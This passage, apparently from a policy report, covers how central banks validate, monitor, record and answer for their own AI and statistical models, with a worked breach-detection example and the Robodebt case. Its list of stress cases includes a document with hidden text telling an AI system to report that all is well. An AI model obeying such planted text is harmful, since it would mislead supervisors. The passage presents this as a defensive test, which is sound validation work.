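A footnote in the new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI systems as "novel and rapidly evolving", while simpler machine-learning models remain in scope. Banks must decide for themselves how to control the excluded systems. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) reports that the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, and that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, wanted an assessment of whether existing guidance on AI was "fit for the future".

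The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin of 4 November named after the US government's new term for AI, announced a framework to help bank examiners assess these systems. The framework (OCC, 2026) suggests judging risk more by what could go wrong and how much freedom a system has than by how advanced it is. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks, so it only partly closes the gap in the April guidance.

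The OCC discloses that it used AI to help prepare the framework and that "a human" reviewed, edited and approved it. That is more than many authorities disclose, but a bank that finds a mistake can't learn from the disclosure which official to ask.

The April guidance also changed the definition of model risk. SR 11-7 referred to "adverse consequences", which included damage to a bank's reputation. The new text refers to "adverse financial consequences". This may make little difference to a commercial bank, which usually loses money when its models fail. But if a supervisor's model does not flag a failing bank, the losses fall on depositors and taxpayers, and the supervisor may lose no money. A central bank adapting these rules would do better to combine the older American definition of harm with the broader British definition of a model.

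### How the Federal Reserve tests its own models

The Federal Reserve already has to validate its own models, because they help determine how much capital the largest American banks must hold. In its annual stress test, it uses them to estimate how much each bank would lose in a hypothetical recession. The estimate helps set the bank's stress capital buffer, and a bank that falls below its buffer faces limits on dividends and bonuses. If a model overstates losses on credit cards, card lenders have to hold capital they don't need, and if it understates those losses, the lenders are weaker than they appear in the published results.

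These models are mostly conventional statistics, but the same question arises as with AI: who checks the authority's own work? A dedicated team within the Federal Reserve System validates them. Under the Board's 2019 policy statement on stress testing, the validators and the model developers do not report to each other. Since 2012 a council of outside academics has also advised the Board on validation.

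This arrangement does well on competence and fairly well on incentives. Influence is harder for an outsider to judge because the validators' reports are not public and both teams ultimately work for the same Board.

Two official reviews found weaknesses. In 2015 the Board's inspector general compared the validation programme with SR 11-7 and raised concerns about dependence on key staff and about changes to models late in the annual cycle. The review also found that the model inventory lacked some useful information, and that validators needed to document more clearly the limits they had run into.

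A year later GAO reported a more serious problem. The stress test combines many models, and the Federal Reserve had concentrated on checking them one by one. It had not managed the risk of the whole system in the same way, or worked out how uncertain the final capital figures were. If the test showed that a bank would have capital worth 8% of its assets after the recession, the Board would want to know whether the margin of error was half a percentage point or two points. In SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve had told banks to consider the combined risk of their models, so it had fallen short of its own advice.

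The main change since 2025 is that outsiders can examine the models. Banking groups sued the Board in December 2024, arguing that it should have let the public comment on the models. In October 2025 the Board published detailed documentation of them and proposed to seek public comment before making major changes. In February 2026 it voted to leave banks' existing buffers in place until 2027 so that it could consider the comments.

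Publication brings in well-informed critics, but most of them have the bias that SR 11-7 described. A bank will complain about a model that overstates its losses but not about one that understates them. Michael Barr, a member of the Board, also warned that banks could adjust their holdings to suit models they had seen. The Board therefore still needs internal validators, who have no capital of their own at stake. Publication does at least make the Board defend its models to outsiders.

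### Validating a tool that extracts facts

Validators can compare the number a stress-test model produces with other numbers, but a language model produces text, which can go wrong in more ways. Suppose a supervisor wants a tool to read the 6,000 risk papers that banks send it each year and report any breach of a bank's liquidity limit, with its date and size. The case and its figures are invented, but the steps would suit most tools of this kind.

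**Stated use.** The tool's owner starts by writing down what the tool is for and which uses are ruled out, because validators can't otherwise decide which errors matter. Here, the tool points an analyst to possible breaches, and the analyst opens the page before contacting the bank. Staff may not treat an empty result as proof that no breach occurred, or feed the results into a risk score.

The validators build a test set by drawing 300 papers at random from the past year, leaving out any that the developers used to adjust the tool. Two experienced supervisors read each paper separately, and a third settles any disagreement, which gives the validators an answer key. At 40 minutes per reading, the first two readers need 400 hours. This is the most time-consuming part of the test, but the institution can reuse the key whenever the tool changes.

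If the tool made no errors on 300 papers, the validators could say with 95% confidence only that its error rate is below about 1%, which could still mean 60 wrong papers a year. The limit comes from the chance that a tool with error rate *p* makes no errors in *n* independent papers, which is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 papers without an error, and 4,000 hours of reading.

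The rule also assumes that the papers are independent. If the 300 papers came from 30 banks, and each bank used the same template every month, the tool might get all of a bank's papers right or all of them wrong. The test might then provide little more information than a test on 30 independent papers, for which the limit is about 10%.

**Error types.** In this example the tool does make mistakes.

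| | Paper reports a breach | Paper reports no breach |
|---|---|---|
| Tool reports a breach | 54 | 3 |
| Tool reports no breach | 6 | 237 |

The tool is right about 291 of the 300 papers, or 97%, but a tool that answered "no breach" every time would score 80%. More importantly, the tool missed six of the 60 breaches, or 10%. Because 60 is a small sample, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 4% and 20%.

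The three invented breaches matter much less, since an analyst who opens the page will see the mistake within minutes. Validators should also check the details of the 54 breaches that the tool found. It might have read £3 billion as £3 million, or attributed a subsidiary's breach to its parent company.

**Comparison with human readers.** A fair test compares the tool with analysts working at their normal speed, because the people who prepared the answer key had far more time. Suppose the analysts miss four of the 60 breaches and the tool misses six. That difference is too small to show that people are better. But if both missed only one of the same breaches, they mostly miss different ones, and using both could catch nearly all of them.

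That depends on the analysts reading as carefully when they can see the tool's answer, and the experiments on human review give good reason to doubt that they would. The validators should therefore also test analysts who are using the tool, because the supervisor will rely on the two together.

**Stress cases.** A random sample may contain few of the papers most likely to cause trouble, so the validators add some on purpose:

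- scanned pages, and tables that run over two pages;
- a limit that changed halfway through the quarter;
- sentences such as "no further breach occurred after 3 March", which imply an earlier one;
- a paper that mentions another bank's breach;
- hidden text instructing an AI system to report that all is well;
- the same paper submitted five times, to see whether the answer changes.

The validators should report these results separately from the random sample. Combining the two would make the tool look worse than it is in everyday use, and omitting these results would hide its weak points.

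The validators find that 12 of the 60 breaches were on scanned pages. The tool missed four of those 12, but only two of the other 48. They recommend approving the tool for typed papers and sending any paper with scanned pages to an analyst. The approval lapses after a year, or as soon as the underlying model changes.

Analysts then have to keep to these limits. In SS1/23, the Prudential Regulation Authority makes a model's users accountable for using it only for its intended purpose and allowing for its known limitations. If the validators recommend repairing or rebuilding a model, the person or body that approves it must make sure this happens. This duty is sensible because validators who can only recommend changes may lack the influence that effective challenge requires.

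A deputy governor might want to use the tool before the tests are finished, perhaps because several banks are in trouble at once. The US Federal Reserve's 2026 *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* allows for this when the need is urgent, and suggests telling users about the model's limitations and restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. A public authority should also record who made the exception and when it ends, or an emergency tool could stay in use for years without a full test.

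### Drift

A tool that passed its tests can become less reliable because of drift, even if no one changes the tool. For example, banks may adopt a new reporting template or start to describe their problems in different words.

Banks often look for drift in their credit models with the population stability index. Staff sort the data into groups, known as bins, and compare each bin's share at the time of testing (the expected share) with its share now (the actual share):

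PSI = sum over all bins of (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share ÷ expected share)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The index is zero if the shares are the same, and it grows as they move apart. In the example, suppose 80% of the papers were fully typed and 20% had scanned pages when the validators tested the tool, and a year later the split is 60% to 40%.

| Papers | Expected share | Actual share | Difference | ln(actual ÷ expected) | Product |
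|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully typed | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.20 | −0.288 | 0.058 |
| With scanned pages | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.693 | 0.139 |
| Total | | | | | about 0.20 |

By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little change and a value above 0.25 means a major change, so 0.20 is a reason to investigate. The value depends partly on how staff choose the bins.

The index measures how much the mix has changed, but not whether the change does any harm. It would also be 0.20 if the split had moved from 60/40 to 80/20, which would have made the tool's work easier. Here, the change doubles the analysts' work, because they have to read every paper with scanned pages. Their load rises from 1,200 papers a year, which take 800 hours, to 2,400 papers, which take 1,600. If nobody gives them more time, they will probably start to skim.

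The index can miss serious problems in a tool that reads text. If banks started writing "temporary variance" instead of "breach", the tool could miss most breaches while the split between typed and scanned papers stayed the same. Staff could track the share of papers in which the tool reports a breach, but that share might not change if new false alarms replaced the missed breaches. The index also wouldn't detect a supplier's change to the underlying model, since the papers would be the same.

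Only a comparison with correct answers can reveal such faults. One method is to have analysts read 50 new papers a month without seeing the tool's results, then compare the two. If the tool gets 5% of papers wrong, a sample of 50 has about a 92% chance of including at least one error. If it gets 1% wrong, the chance is about 40%, so staff need to combine several months of results. The Prudential Regulation Authority also expects banks to analyse overrides, cases in which staff adjusted or rejected a model's output. A sudden rise in overrides may be the first sign that something has changed.

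### Models that somebody else built

Most central banks will buy their language models, because few could afford to build one. In the United States and the United Kingdom, supervisors tell commercial banks that they must still test models they buy. The Federal Reserve accepts that a supplier may withhold its code, data or methods, but still wants the bank to understand the model's design and the data behind it. The Prudential Regulation Authority wants banks to satisfy themselves that a bought model meets their own validation standards, and to monitor it using their own results.

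The first of these demands is hard to meet for a large language model. The company that built it will rarely reveal much about its training data, and the data may be too vast for a customer to assess. A central bank can still test how the model handles the bank's own documents, because the steps above need no access to the model's code. But these steps can't show why the model fails, so the bank will find it harder to predict how the model would handle a kind of document that nobody tested.

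Suppliers also change their models. A central bank can often ask for a version that will stay the same until the supplier withdraws it, but the supplier then decides when the replacement has to be tested. If the supplier gives three months' notice, and the central bank needs two months to test the replacement and another to correct any faults, there is no time to spare. If the software always uses the supplier's latest version, staff may not know that the model has changed and needs testing.

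Another difficulty is that so many organisations depend on so few suppliers. Under the 2026 guidance, banks should consider faults that could affect several models at once. Like an AI agent and its monitor, a tool that summarises documents and one that checks the summaries may overlook the same things if both run on the same model. Staff at the banks that a central bank supervises may also use that model to write risk papers, and the supervisor's tool might then be poor at spotting bad news in the phrases that the model tends to produce. The supervisor could test for this by including AI-written papers among its stress cases.

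A good contract can make some of these problems easier to manage.

| Contract term | What it allows the authority to do | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed version, with notice of changes | Test the new version before staff rely on it | The supplier can still withdraw the old one |
| Disclosure of test results and known faults | Aim its own tests at likely weaknesses | The supplier may have tested very different documents |
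| A right to audit | Check how the supplier handles confidential data | An audit of security says little about accuracy |
| Prompt notice of incidents | Suspend the tool and review the work it affected | Staff can't find that work unless they recorded where they used the tool |
| Help with leaving | Recover its data and keep the service running during a handover | The service may stop before the handover can begin |

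A small central bank may not be able to get all of these terms from a company with millions of customers. It could negotiate jointly with other public bodies, or choose a smaller supplier. It could also run an openly available model on its own computers, so that nobody else can change or withdraw it, but it would need staff who can maintain and secure the system. If a supplier refuses to give notice of changes, the central bank can limit the product to low-risk work such as drafting, and not use it for supervisory findings.

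### When a supplier is suddenly gone

American agencies learned in 2026 that they could lose a supplier for reasons unrelated to the quality of its product. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the technology of Anthropic, an AI company, after it refused to drop limits on how the military could use its models. A few days later the Treasury and the Federal Housing Finance Agency announced that they were ending all use of Anthropic's products. In late March a federal judge in California issued a preliminary injunction against the order.

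No validation test could have predicted this, and a clause requiring the supplier to give notice would not have helped, because the customer's own government ended the arrangement. Even after the injunction, an agency that had already moved its work to another company had to consider whether moving back was worth the risk of another reversal.

An authority can prepare for such a loss by owning everything it would need to start again, including its instructions to the model, its records of past outputs, and especially the test papers and answer key. With the key, the supervisor in the example could run a replacement model on the 300 papers and have the main results within days, rather than first needing two people to spend 400 hours reading. The supervisor could save more time by testing a second supplier's model every year, even if it never expects to use that model.

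The replacement model will make different mistakes, so it needs its own approval. Until the validators have finished, analysts have to read the papers themselves. At 6,000 papers a year and 40 minutes each, this takes about 77 hours a week, or two people's time. The exit plan will not work if the executive has already assigned those two people to other jobs.

### What a contract cannot transfer

Suppose the supplier updates its model without notice, and the tool starts reporting breaches that never happened. A busy analyst trusts one of these reports, and the supervisor orders the bank to hire consultants to repair its controls. The bank spends £200,000 before anyone notices the error. The contract might oblige the supplier to compensate the authority, and a generous one could shift the whole cost to the supplier, but software companies usually cap what they will pay, often at about a year's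 fees.

It could not make the supplier answerable for the order, because the supplier had no legal power to issue or withdraw it. A parliamentary committee could invite the company to explain its update, but the company could not say why the analyst failed to open the page, or why the authority was using a model that could change overnight. The authority's own officials would have to answer those questions. The Prudential Regulation Authority treats commercial banks in the same way, holding their boards and senior managers ultimately responsible for model risk even when an outside company supplies the model.

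The contract still affects how well those officials can account for the tool. If it gives the authority notice of changes and access to incident reports, the tool's owner can find out what happened and which other banks received a faulty finding. If the authority gave up those rights for a lower price, the executive who approved the purchase would also have to explain that choice.

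## Records, incidents and outside scrutiny

When a supplier's update causes an AI tool to produce faulty findings, an authority can identify the other banks that received them only if its staff recorded where they used the tool. An auditor or judge who examines one of those findings two years later needs the same record, because by then the analyst may have changed jobs and the supplier may have withdrawn the model.

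### What to record

When AI plays a material role in an analysis, Mustacchi wants the institution to be able to reconstruct what the system produced, who reviewed it, what limitations they identified, whether anyone questioned or overrode it, and who took responsibility for using it. The record must also include the exact version of the model and the input document. Without those, nobody can tell whether the model, the document or the reviewer caused a mistake.

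The example below is for a fictional letter to a bank. The supervisor used the tool that searches banks' risk papers for breaches of liquidity limits. Validators had approved the tool only for fully typed papers.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Letter of 14 May telling the bank to report its liquidity daily for three months |
| Model version | Breach finder 3.2, running on the supplier's model of 2 March |
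| Input | The bank's April risk paper, 48 pages, with a link to the stored copy |
| Output | "Limit breached on 9 April by £41 million, page 31" |
| Limits noted | Paper fully typed, so within the tool's approval; the tool may miss other breaches |
| Reviewer | The analyst, who read page 31 and the bank's daily returns for April |
| Changes or overrides | Amount corrected to £14 million |
| Bank's response | Accepts the breach, but says it lasted one day |
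| Official who relied on it | Head of the supervision team, who would have sent the letter on the evidence of page 31 alone |

The corrected amount is good evidence that somebody opened the page. The last entry shows whether the decision would stand without the tool, which is the question a court is most likely to ask.

Staff should store the language model's output itself, because the same question can produce a different output the next day. They should also finish the record before sending the decision letter, because afterwards they may write it to defend the decision.

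The record for a tool that ranks or selects cases should also include the cases it left out. Suppose supervisors read only the top 40 of 200 ranked filings, and the bank ranked 41st fails. An inquiry can find out how close that bank came to being read only if someone kept the whole ranking, which takes almost no storage.

### What recording costs

Written records take time. If 1,000 employees each ask an assistant ten questions a day for 220 days, they ask 2.2 million questions a year. Documenting them at two minutes each would take about 73,000 hours, more than 40 people's full-time work. By contrast, documenting 500 supervisory letters at 15 minutes each would take 125 hours.

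An authority should keep full records only for material uses, where a different output could have changed the decision or what the decision-makers discussed. For everything else, software can automatically log the time, user, model version, question and answer. The weakness is that staff have to judge what is material before they know what will go wrong. Keeping the automatic logs for a year or two reduces this problem, because an investigator can still build a rough record of a use that seemed trivial at the time.

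The logs are themselves a risk, since a supervisor's questions about a bank reveal what the supervisor suspects. The Federal Reserve already has trouble limiting access to such material in OASIS, the system where its examiners document their work on the largest banks. According to CIGFO's *Annual Report of the Council of Inspectors General on Financial Oversight* (2026), the Board's inspector general found that users could see more sensitive information than their assignments appeared to warrant. Adding every AI conversation to such a system would make a leak more damaging. An authority needs to restrict access to the logs more tightly than access to the tools, and to set a date for deleting the logs.

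### Incidents and near misses

An authority can define an AI incident as an event in which a tool's output, failure or misuse contributes to harm, a wrong decision or a broken rule. In a near miss, somebody catches the fault before it has an effect. Neither definition should include every mistake. The breach finder was wrong about 3% of papers when validators tested it, so at 6,000 papers a year it would make about 180 errors even when working as expected. If the risk team received a report on each one, it would soon stop reading them.

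| Event | How to treat it | Whom to tell | What happens to the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| An analyst opens the page and finds no breach there | Expected error | The tool's owner, in a monthly count | Stays in use |
| A draft letter repeats the false breach, and a manager stops it | Near miss | The owner and the risk team, that week | Stays in use while the owner looks for similar cases |
| The bank receives the letter | Incident | The decision-maker, the executive in charge and the bank, that day | Suspended for supervisory findings |
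| An assistant shows a bank's papers to staff with no right to see them | Incident | Security and data protection, at once | Suspended completely |

A rise in expected errors should also count as an incident. If the monthly count triples, something has probably changed, even if analysts caught every mistake.

Suspending a tool should be easier than restarting it. The owner, the risk team and the executive should each be able to switch it off without the others' approval, since waiting for a meeting could expose more banks to the fault. Only the executive should be able to restart it, and only after someone independent of the owner has tested the repair. The executive also needs enough staff to do the work by hand while the tool is off, or there will be strong pressure to keep a faulty tool running.

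In its October 2025 compliance plan, the Federal Reserve Board said it has software that detects breaches of its AI policy and can terminate AI that does not comply. It also planned to use other AI agents to detect inaccurate or fabricated content. These controls are useful, but a tool can comply with every policy and still be wrong. Under the plan, improper use may also lead to disciplinary action, which could discourage staff from reporting near misses.

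### Reopening decisions

Suppose the owner discovers on 24 June that the breach finder has been inventing breaches. The supplier says it changed the model on 3 June. The tool last passed its weekly check on 1 June, so the owner should search from then in case the supplier is wrong about the date.

The tool has read about 350 papers since then. It reported breaches in 90 of them, and supervisors sent 12 letters as a result. At 40 minutes a paper, reading all 350 again would take 233 hours, so the order matters:

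1. The papers behind the 12 letters take eight hours, and a bank may be spending money because of one of those letters.
2. The 260 papers in which the tool found nothing take 173 hours. They could conceal a bank that really is short of cash.
3. The other 78 reported breaches take 52 hours, and can wait because nobody has acted on them.

Staff might easily skip the second group, since no bank will complain that a supervisor failed to criticise it. If staff cannot read all 260 papers quickly, they should start with the banks that supervisors already worry about.

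Someone other than the original decision-maker then checks whether the remaining evidence supports each letter. If it does, the letter can stand with a corrected record. If it doesn't, the authority should withdraw the letter, tell the bank why, and remove the false breach from any risk score or briefing that used it.

Withdrawing an unjustified order is usually simple because the bank will welcome it. Correcting an error that favoured the bank is harder, because a bank permitted to pay a dividend, for example, may already have paid it, and the law may protect its reliance on the permission. The supervisor would often do better to make a new decision on the present facts than to undo the old one.

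The authority should tell the bank about the fault even if the letter remains in effect. A bank cannot challenge a tool's part in a decision if it never learns that the tool was used or that it failed.

### Why few errors are public

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which covers seven American financial regulators, describes no case in which an AI error misled one of them. The Bank of England's strategy and annual report, which discuss its own AI use, do not describe such a case either.

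The lack of publicly reported AI errors is weak evidence that errors are rare. The regulators told GAO that they were not using generative AI for supervision or market oversight at the end of 2024, so some of the most likely errors could not yet have occurred. Staff also correct many mistakes before anyone outside sees them. When an error does reach a bank, both sides have reasons to settle it quietly, because the supervisor wants to protect its reputation and the bank does not want depositors to learn that a supervisor had doubts about it.

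An authority may also lack the means to notice its errors. In an example from outside finance, FedScoop reports that the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs found clinical staff using generative AI chat tools without proper governance, which limited the department's ability to monitor errors. A central bank with the same weakness could truthfully report that it knew of no AI errors.

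### Who can demand an answer

Several bodies can act as a central bank's forum in Bovens's sense, and they can obtain very different things.

| Body | What it can obtain | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Logs, tools and staff, at short notice | Works for the institution and rarely publishes |
| Inspector general | Agency records and interviews | Can recommend changes but not order them |
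| National auditor | Documents and interviews, often from several agencies | May have no access to monetary policy |
| Parliamentary committee | Public answers from senior officials | Members seldom see the files |
| Court | Evidence and reasons, and it can quash a decision | Somebody has to sue |
| Complaints body | The file on one person's or firm's case | Can usually only recommend a remedy |

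Only internal auditors can check often enough to keep up with a tool that changes every month. They could trace 20 decision records from the letter back to the original page. They should also take 20 letters with no AI record and check the logs to see whether their writers used AI anyway. The second test matters more, because staff who use AI without recording it are the least likely to have followed the other rules.

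GAO's 18-month audit, from November 2023 to May 2025, shows what a national auditor can and can't do. GAO compared the regulators' guidance for banks on managing models with the NIST framework, practice by practice, and had a second analyst check the scores. It examined the regulators' own AI less closely, reviewing policies, strategies and inventories and interviewing officials, but not testing the tools. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency had not published its inventory in time, so GAO relied on what the agency's officials said.

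GAO found that the Federal Reserve and the SEC used AI for the most activities. The National Credit Union Administration (NCUA), which supervises America's member-owned credit unions, used it in stress tests. If the AI analysis predicted that a credit union would fall short of its minimum capital, examiners considered other information before acting. All the regulators told GAO that their general technology policies covered AI, and some were writing policies specific to AI.

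GAO's one new recommendation concerned credit unions' models rather than regulators' own. It asked the NCUA to write fuller guidance covering more kinds of model, though it cannot compel the agency to do so. The NCUA generally agreed and promised to review current practice, but GAO replied that it should also update the guidance. Two months later, according to CU Times (2025), the NCUA had concluded that guidance tailored to specific uses of AI would work better.

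The Federal Reserve inspector general's *2025–2026 Major Management Challenges for the Board* (2025) listed AI for the first time. The inspector general credited the Board with appointing an acting chief AI officer, writing a policy and starting a generative AI pilot. But the Board had no formal overall plan for investing in AI technology and staff, and most of its AI work was still research and testing with public data. The inspector general wanted the Board to develop its procedures for validating models, reviewing code and assessing security before relying more heavily on AI.

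The Board's compliance plan, published five months later, addresses many of the same issues. It describes routes from pilot to everyday use that include all three procedures, and says the chief data officer's office has taken over strategic oversight of the AI programme. The Board was still working out how much it needed to invest. However, the list of challenges contained no formal recommendations, so the Board did not have to respond to each point.

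The Federal Reserve OIG (2026) made nine recommendations after reviewing how the Board guards against insiders who might leak or steal information. The Board agreed with them and said how it would act on each, and the inspector general will check that it does. AI governance has not had a similar review. It does not appear in the OIG's *Ongoing Work*, a list of current reviews, or in the highlights of its *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) for April to September.

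The NCUA may face closer scrutiny of its use of AI. Its Office of Inspector General names the implementation of AI as one of the agency's five main challenges for 2026 and includes an audit of the subject in that year's work plan, according to regreport.info's *Memo* (2026). It would be more valuable to audit the tools themselves, counting errors and tracing decisions, than to review policies again.

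Britain's Parliament has asked much more about banks' AI than about the central bank's own. The House of Commons Treasury Committee held an inquiry into AI in financial services and criticised the Bank of England for taking a "wait and see" approach. It recommended that the Bank run stress tests specific to AI and press the Treasury to bring major AI and cloud suppliers under the regulators' oversight. In a seven-page letter, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) rejected the criticism and set out the Bank's work.

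One paragraph of the letter is about the Bank's own AI. Breeden writes that AI can potentially help it forecast economic growth and bank distress, and mentions the staff's AI assistants and the PRA's work on supervisory tools. She does not describe how the Bank tests these tools, how often they fail or who answers for them. The committee's two recommendations to the Bank did not ask her to. A member who wanted to know could ask:

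- Which AI tools could change how closely the PRA supervises a bank?
- How many incidents and near misses did staff report last year, and how many decisions did the Bank reopen?
- When reviewers had a wrong output in front of them, how often did they notice?
- Which official can suspend each tool, and when did anyone last do so?

The Bank could answer all of these without naming a bank.

Courts and complaints bodies start from a single case. A court can order an authority to produce documents and can quash its decision, but banks seldom sue a supervisor they will have to deal with for years. Complaining is cheaper than suing. Britain's Financial Regulators Complaints Commissioner can investigate complaints about the PRA, the FCA and the Bank of England and recommend an apology or a payment, but the regulators can refuse. The Federal Reserve Board now names its chief AI officer, Anderson Monken,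 on its website and invites comments through a form, though people who submit one have no right to a reasoned reply.

A body that handles complaints one at a time can correct each error and still miss the fault that causes them all, as Australia learned from Robodebt.

### Robodebt

Robodebt was a scheme for recovering supposed overpayments of welfare benefits, and it did not use AI. *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* reports that the Department of Human Services developed the proposal, the social services minister put it forward as a budget measure in 2015, and the scheme began that year.

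The department compared the income people had reported while on benefits with their annual income in tax records. Entitlement depended on what someone earned each fortnight, which the tax records did not show. The scheme therefore divided the year's income by 26 and treated the average as evidence of what the person had earned in each fortnight.

In a simplified example of the fault, a woman is unemployed for the first 13 fortnights of a year and correctly reports no income. She then finds a job and earns A$26,000 in the other 13. Averaging gives her A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she had no work. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150, the system calculates an overpayment of A$425 a fortnight, or A$5,525 in total. She owes nothing, but has to find old payslips or bank statements to prove it.

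The government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). The scheme was supposed to save A$4.7 billion, but InQueensland (2023) reports that it saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million, a net loss of about A$565 million before compensation.

Officials were warned repeatedly. Lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised in late 2014 that averaging did not fit the law. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's bank supervisor, notes that the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. In 2017 members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal began ruling that averages could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal those rulings, and because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, other recipients could not learn from them. The government did not stop relying solely on averaging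 until November 2019, the same month the Federal Court declared a debt based on it unlawful.

A Royal Commission under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, began work in August 2022. The government gave it more than 958,000 documents, and it heard 115 witnesses over 303 hours, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Holmes called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". APRA quotes her dismay at dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis, and at the failure of the ombudsman, the tribunal and two other oversight bodies to hinder the scheme.

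According to the Goulburn Post, Holmes rejected as "untrue" Scott Morrison's evidence that he had been told averaging was established practice. Morrison, who had proposed the scheme as a minister and later became prime minister, disputed the criticism. Holmes also recommended, in a sealed chapter, that several people be referred for civil or criminal action.

Morrison did not apologise until June 2020, and the government settled a class action that same year. The settlement is reported to be worth either A$1.2 billion or A$1.8 billion, depending largely on how cancelled debts are counted. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

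Sixteen public servants were referred to the public service commissioner. In September 2024 the commissioner found that Kathryn Campbell, who had run the Department of Human Services, had breached the code of conduct 12 times. According to The New Daily (2024), the breaches included failing to seek legal advice, to respond properly to whistleblowers and to inform the minister. Campbell had left the public service the year before, so the commissioner could publish the findings but not demote or fine her. The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate six people Holmes had referred to it, then reversed that decision in February 2025.

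### What a central bank can learn from it

Extensive records did not prevent Robodebt. The government had enough documents to support a Royal Commission's inquiry, and the people in charge were identifiable throughout. But officials had legal advice they did not want to follow, and nobody with access to the files had both the power and the will to stop them. A central bank with perfect records could fail in the same way unless someone outside the responsible department reads them.

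Explaining the method would not have helped much either, since an average is easy to understand. The scheme failed because an average was the wrong evidence for the legal question. Likewise, even an accurate prediction that a bank will breach a rule does not prove that it has breached one, so a supervisor should ask whether a score can lawfully support a decision before asking how accurate the score is.

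Another lesson from the tribunal cases is that when an authority quietly corrects errors one complaint at a time, it should have to count the corrections and report them to someone who can suspend the tool. If five banks in a month show that the breach finder was wrong, the fifth bank should not have to prove its case from the beginning.

Other parts of the Robodebt case apply less well to central banks and financial regulators. Banks have lawyers and accountants, whereas many Robodebt victims had neither the money nor the paperwork to fight a debt notice. A supervisor deals with hundreds of firms, so it can check cases individually, which may be too expensive for a welfare agency with hundreds of thousands of cases. Interest rate decisions do not produce individual debts. An independent central bank has more protection from ministers seeking budget savings, although its own managers may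 have promised savings from AI.

A central bank is at greater risk than Robodebt was of repeated errors going unnoticed. Robodebt's victims could compare their letters, talk to journalists and discover that they had the same problem. American banks generally may not disclose confidential supervisory findings without permission, so two banks that received the same false finding might never learn that they shared the problem.

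### Scrutiny of secret decisions

Some secrecy is necessary. If an authority announced that a faulty tool had wrongly marked a particular bank as close to failure, depositors might still believe the bank was in danger. Publishing a forecast before a decision on interest rates could give some traders an advantage. These risks justify withholding names, methods and timing, but not the number of incidents or the fact that a tool failed.

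Closed sessions let a forum discuss a named bank. Under EU law, the chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board can hold confidential talks with the chair and vice-chairs of the responsible committee of the European Parliament. The MEPs could ask about a particular AI-assisted finding, which they could not do in a public hearing. But a few busy politicians then have to judge technical evidence that they cannot show to anyone else. They would learn more if an auditor had read the decision records first.

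Auditors can also examine confidential material and publish their general findings. GAO may examine the Federal Reserve's supervision, but the law bars it from disclosing information that identifies an open bank and from reviewing monetary policy. The Federal Reserve's inspector general publishes sensitive reviews with passages removed. The Federal Reserve OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026), covering October 2025 to March 2026, disclosed that the Board's information security programme was no longer effective, partly because of how the Board classified confidential supervisory information. The report did not include details that would show attackers where to look.

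Delayed publication works when information loses its sensitivity with age. The Federal Reserve names the banks that borrowed from its emergency lending window about two years later. It publishes transcripts of its interest rate meetings after about five years, and the Bank of England does so after eight. Records released that late are still useful to historians, but they often come too late to hold officials accountable. The Bank's delay is longer than a deputy governor's term, so an official who relied on a bad model may have left by the time the transcript appears, as Campbell had when the commissioner reported.

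A central bank could disclose different information at different times. It could publish the number of AI incidents and reopened decisions every year, give an auditor the details at once, and release an account of each serious case after two years unless doing so would still endanger a bank.

The officials who made an error should not make the final decision on whether to keep it secret. The law governing the Federal Reserve's inspector general is one model. The Board's chair can stop an audit that would require access to policy deliberations whose disclosure could move markets. But the chair must explain the decision in writing, and the inspector general must send that explanation to Congress.
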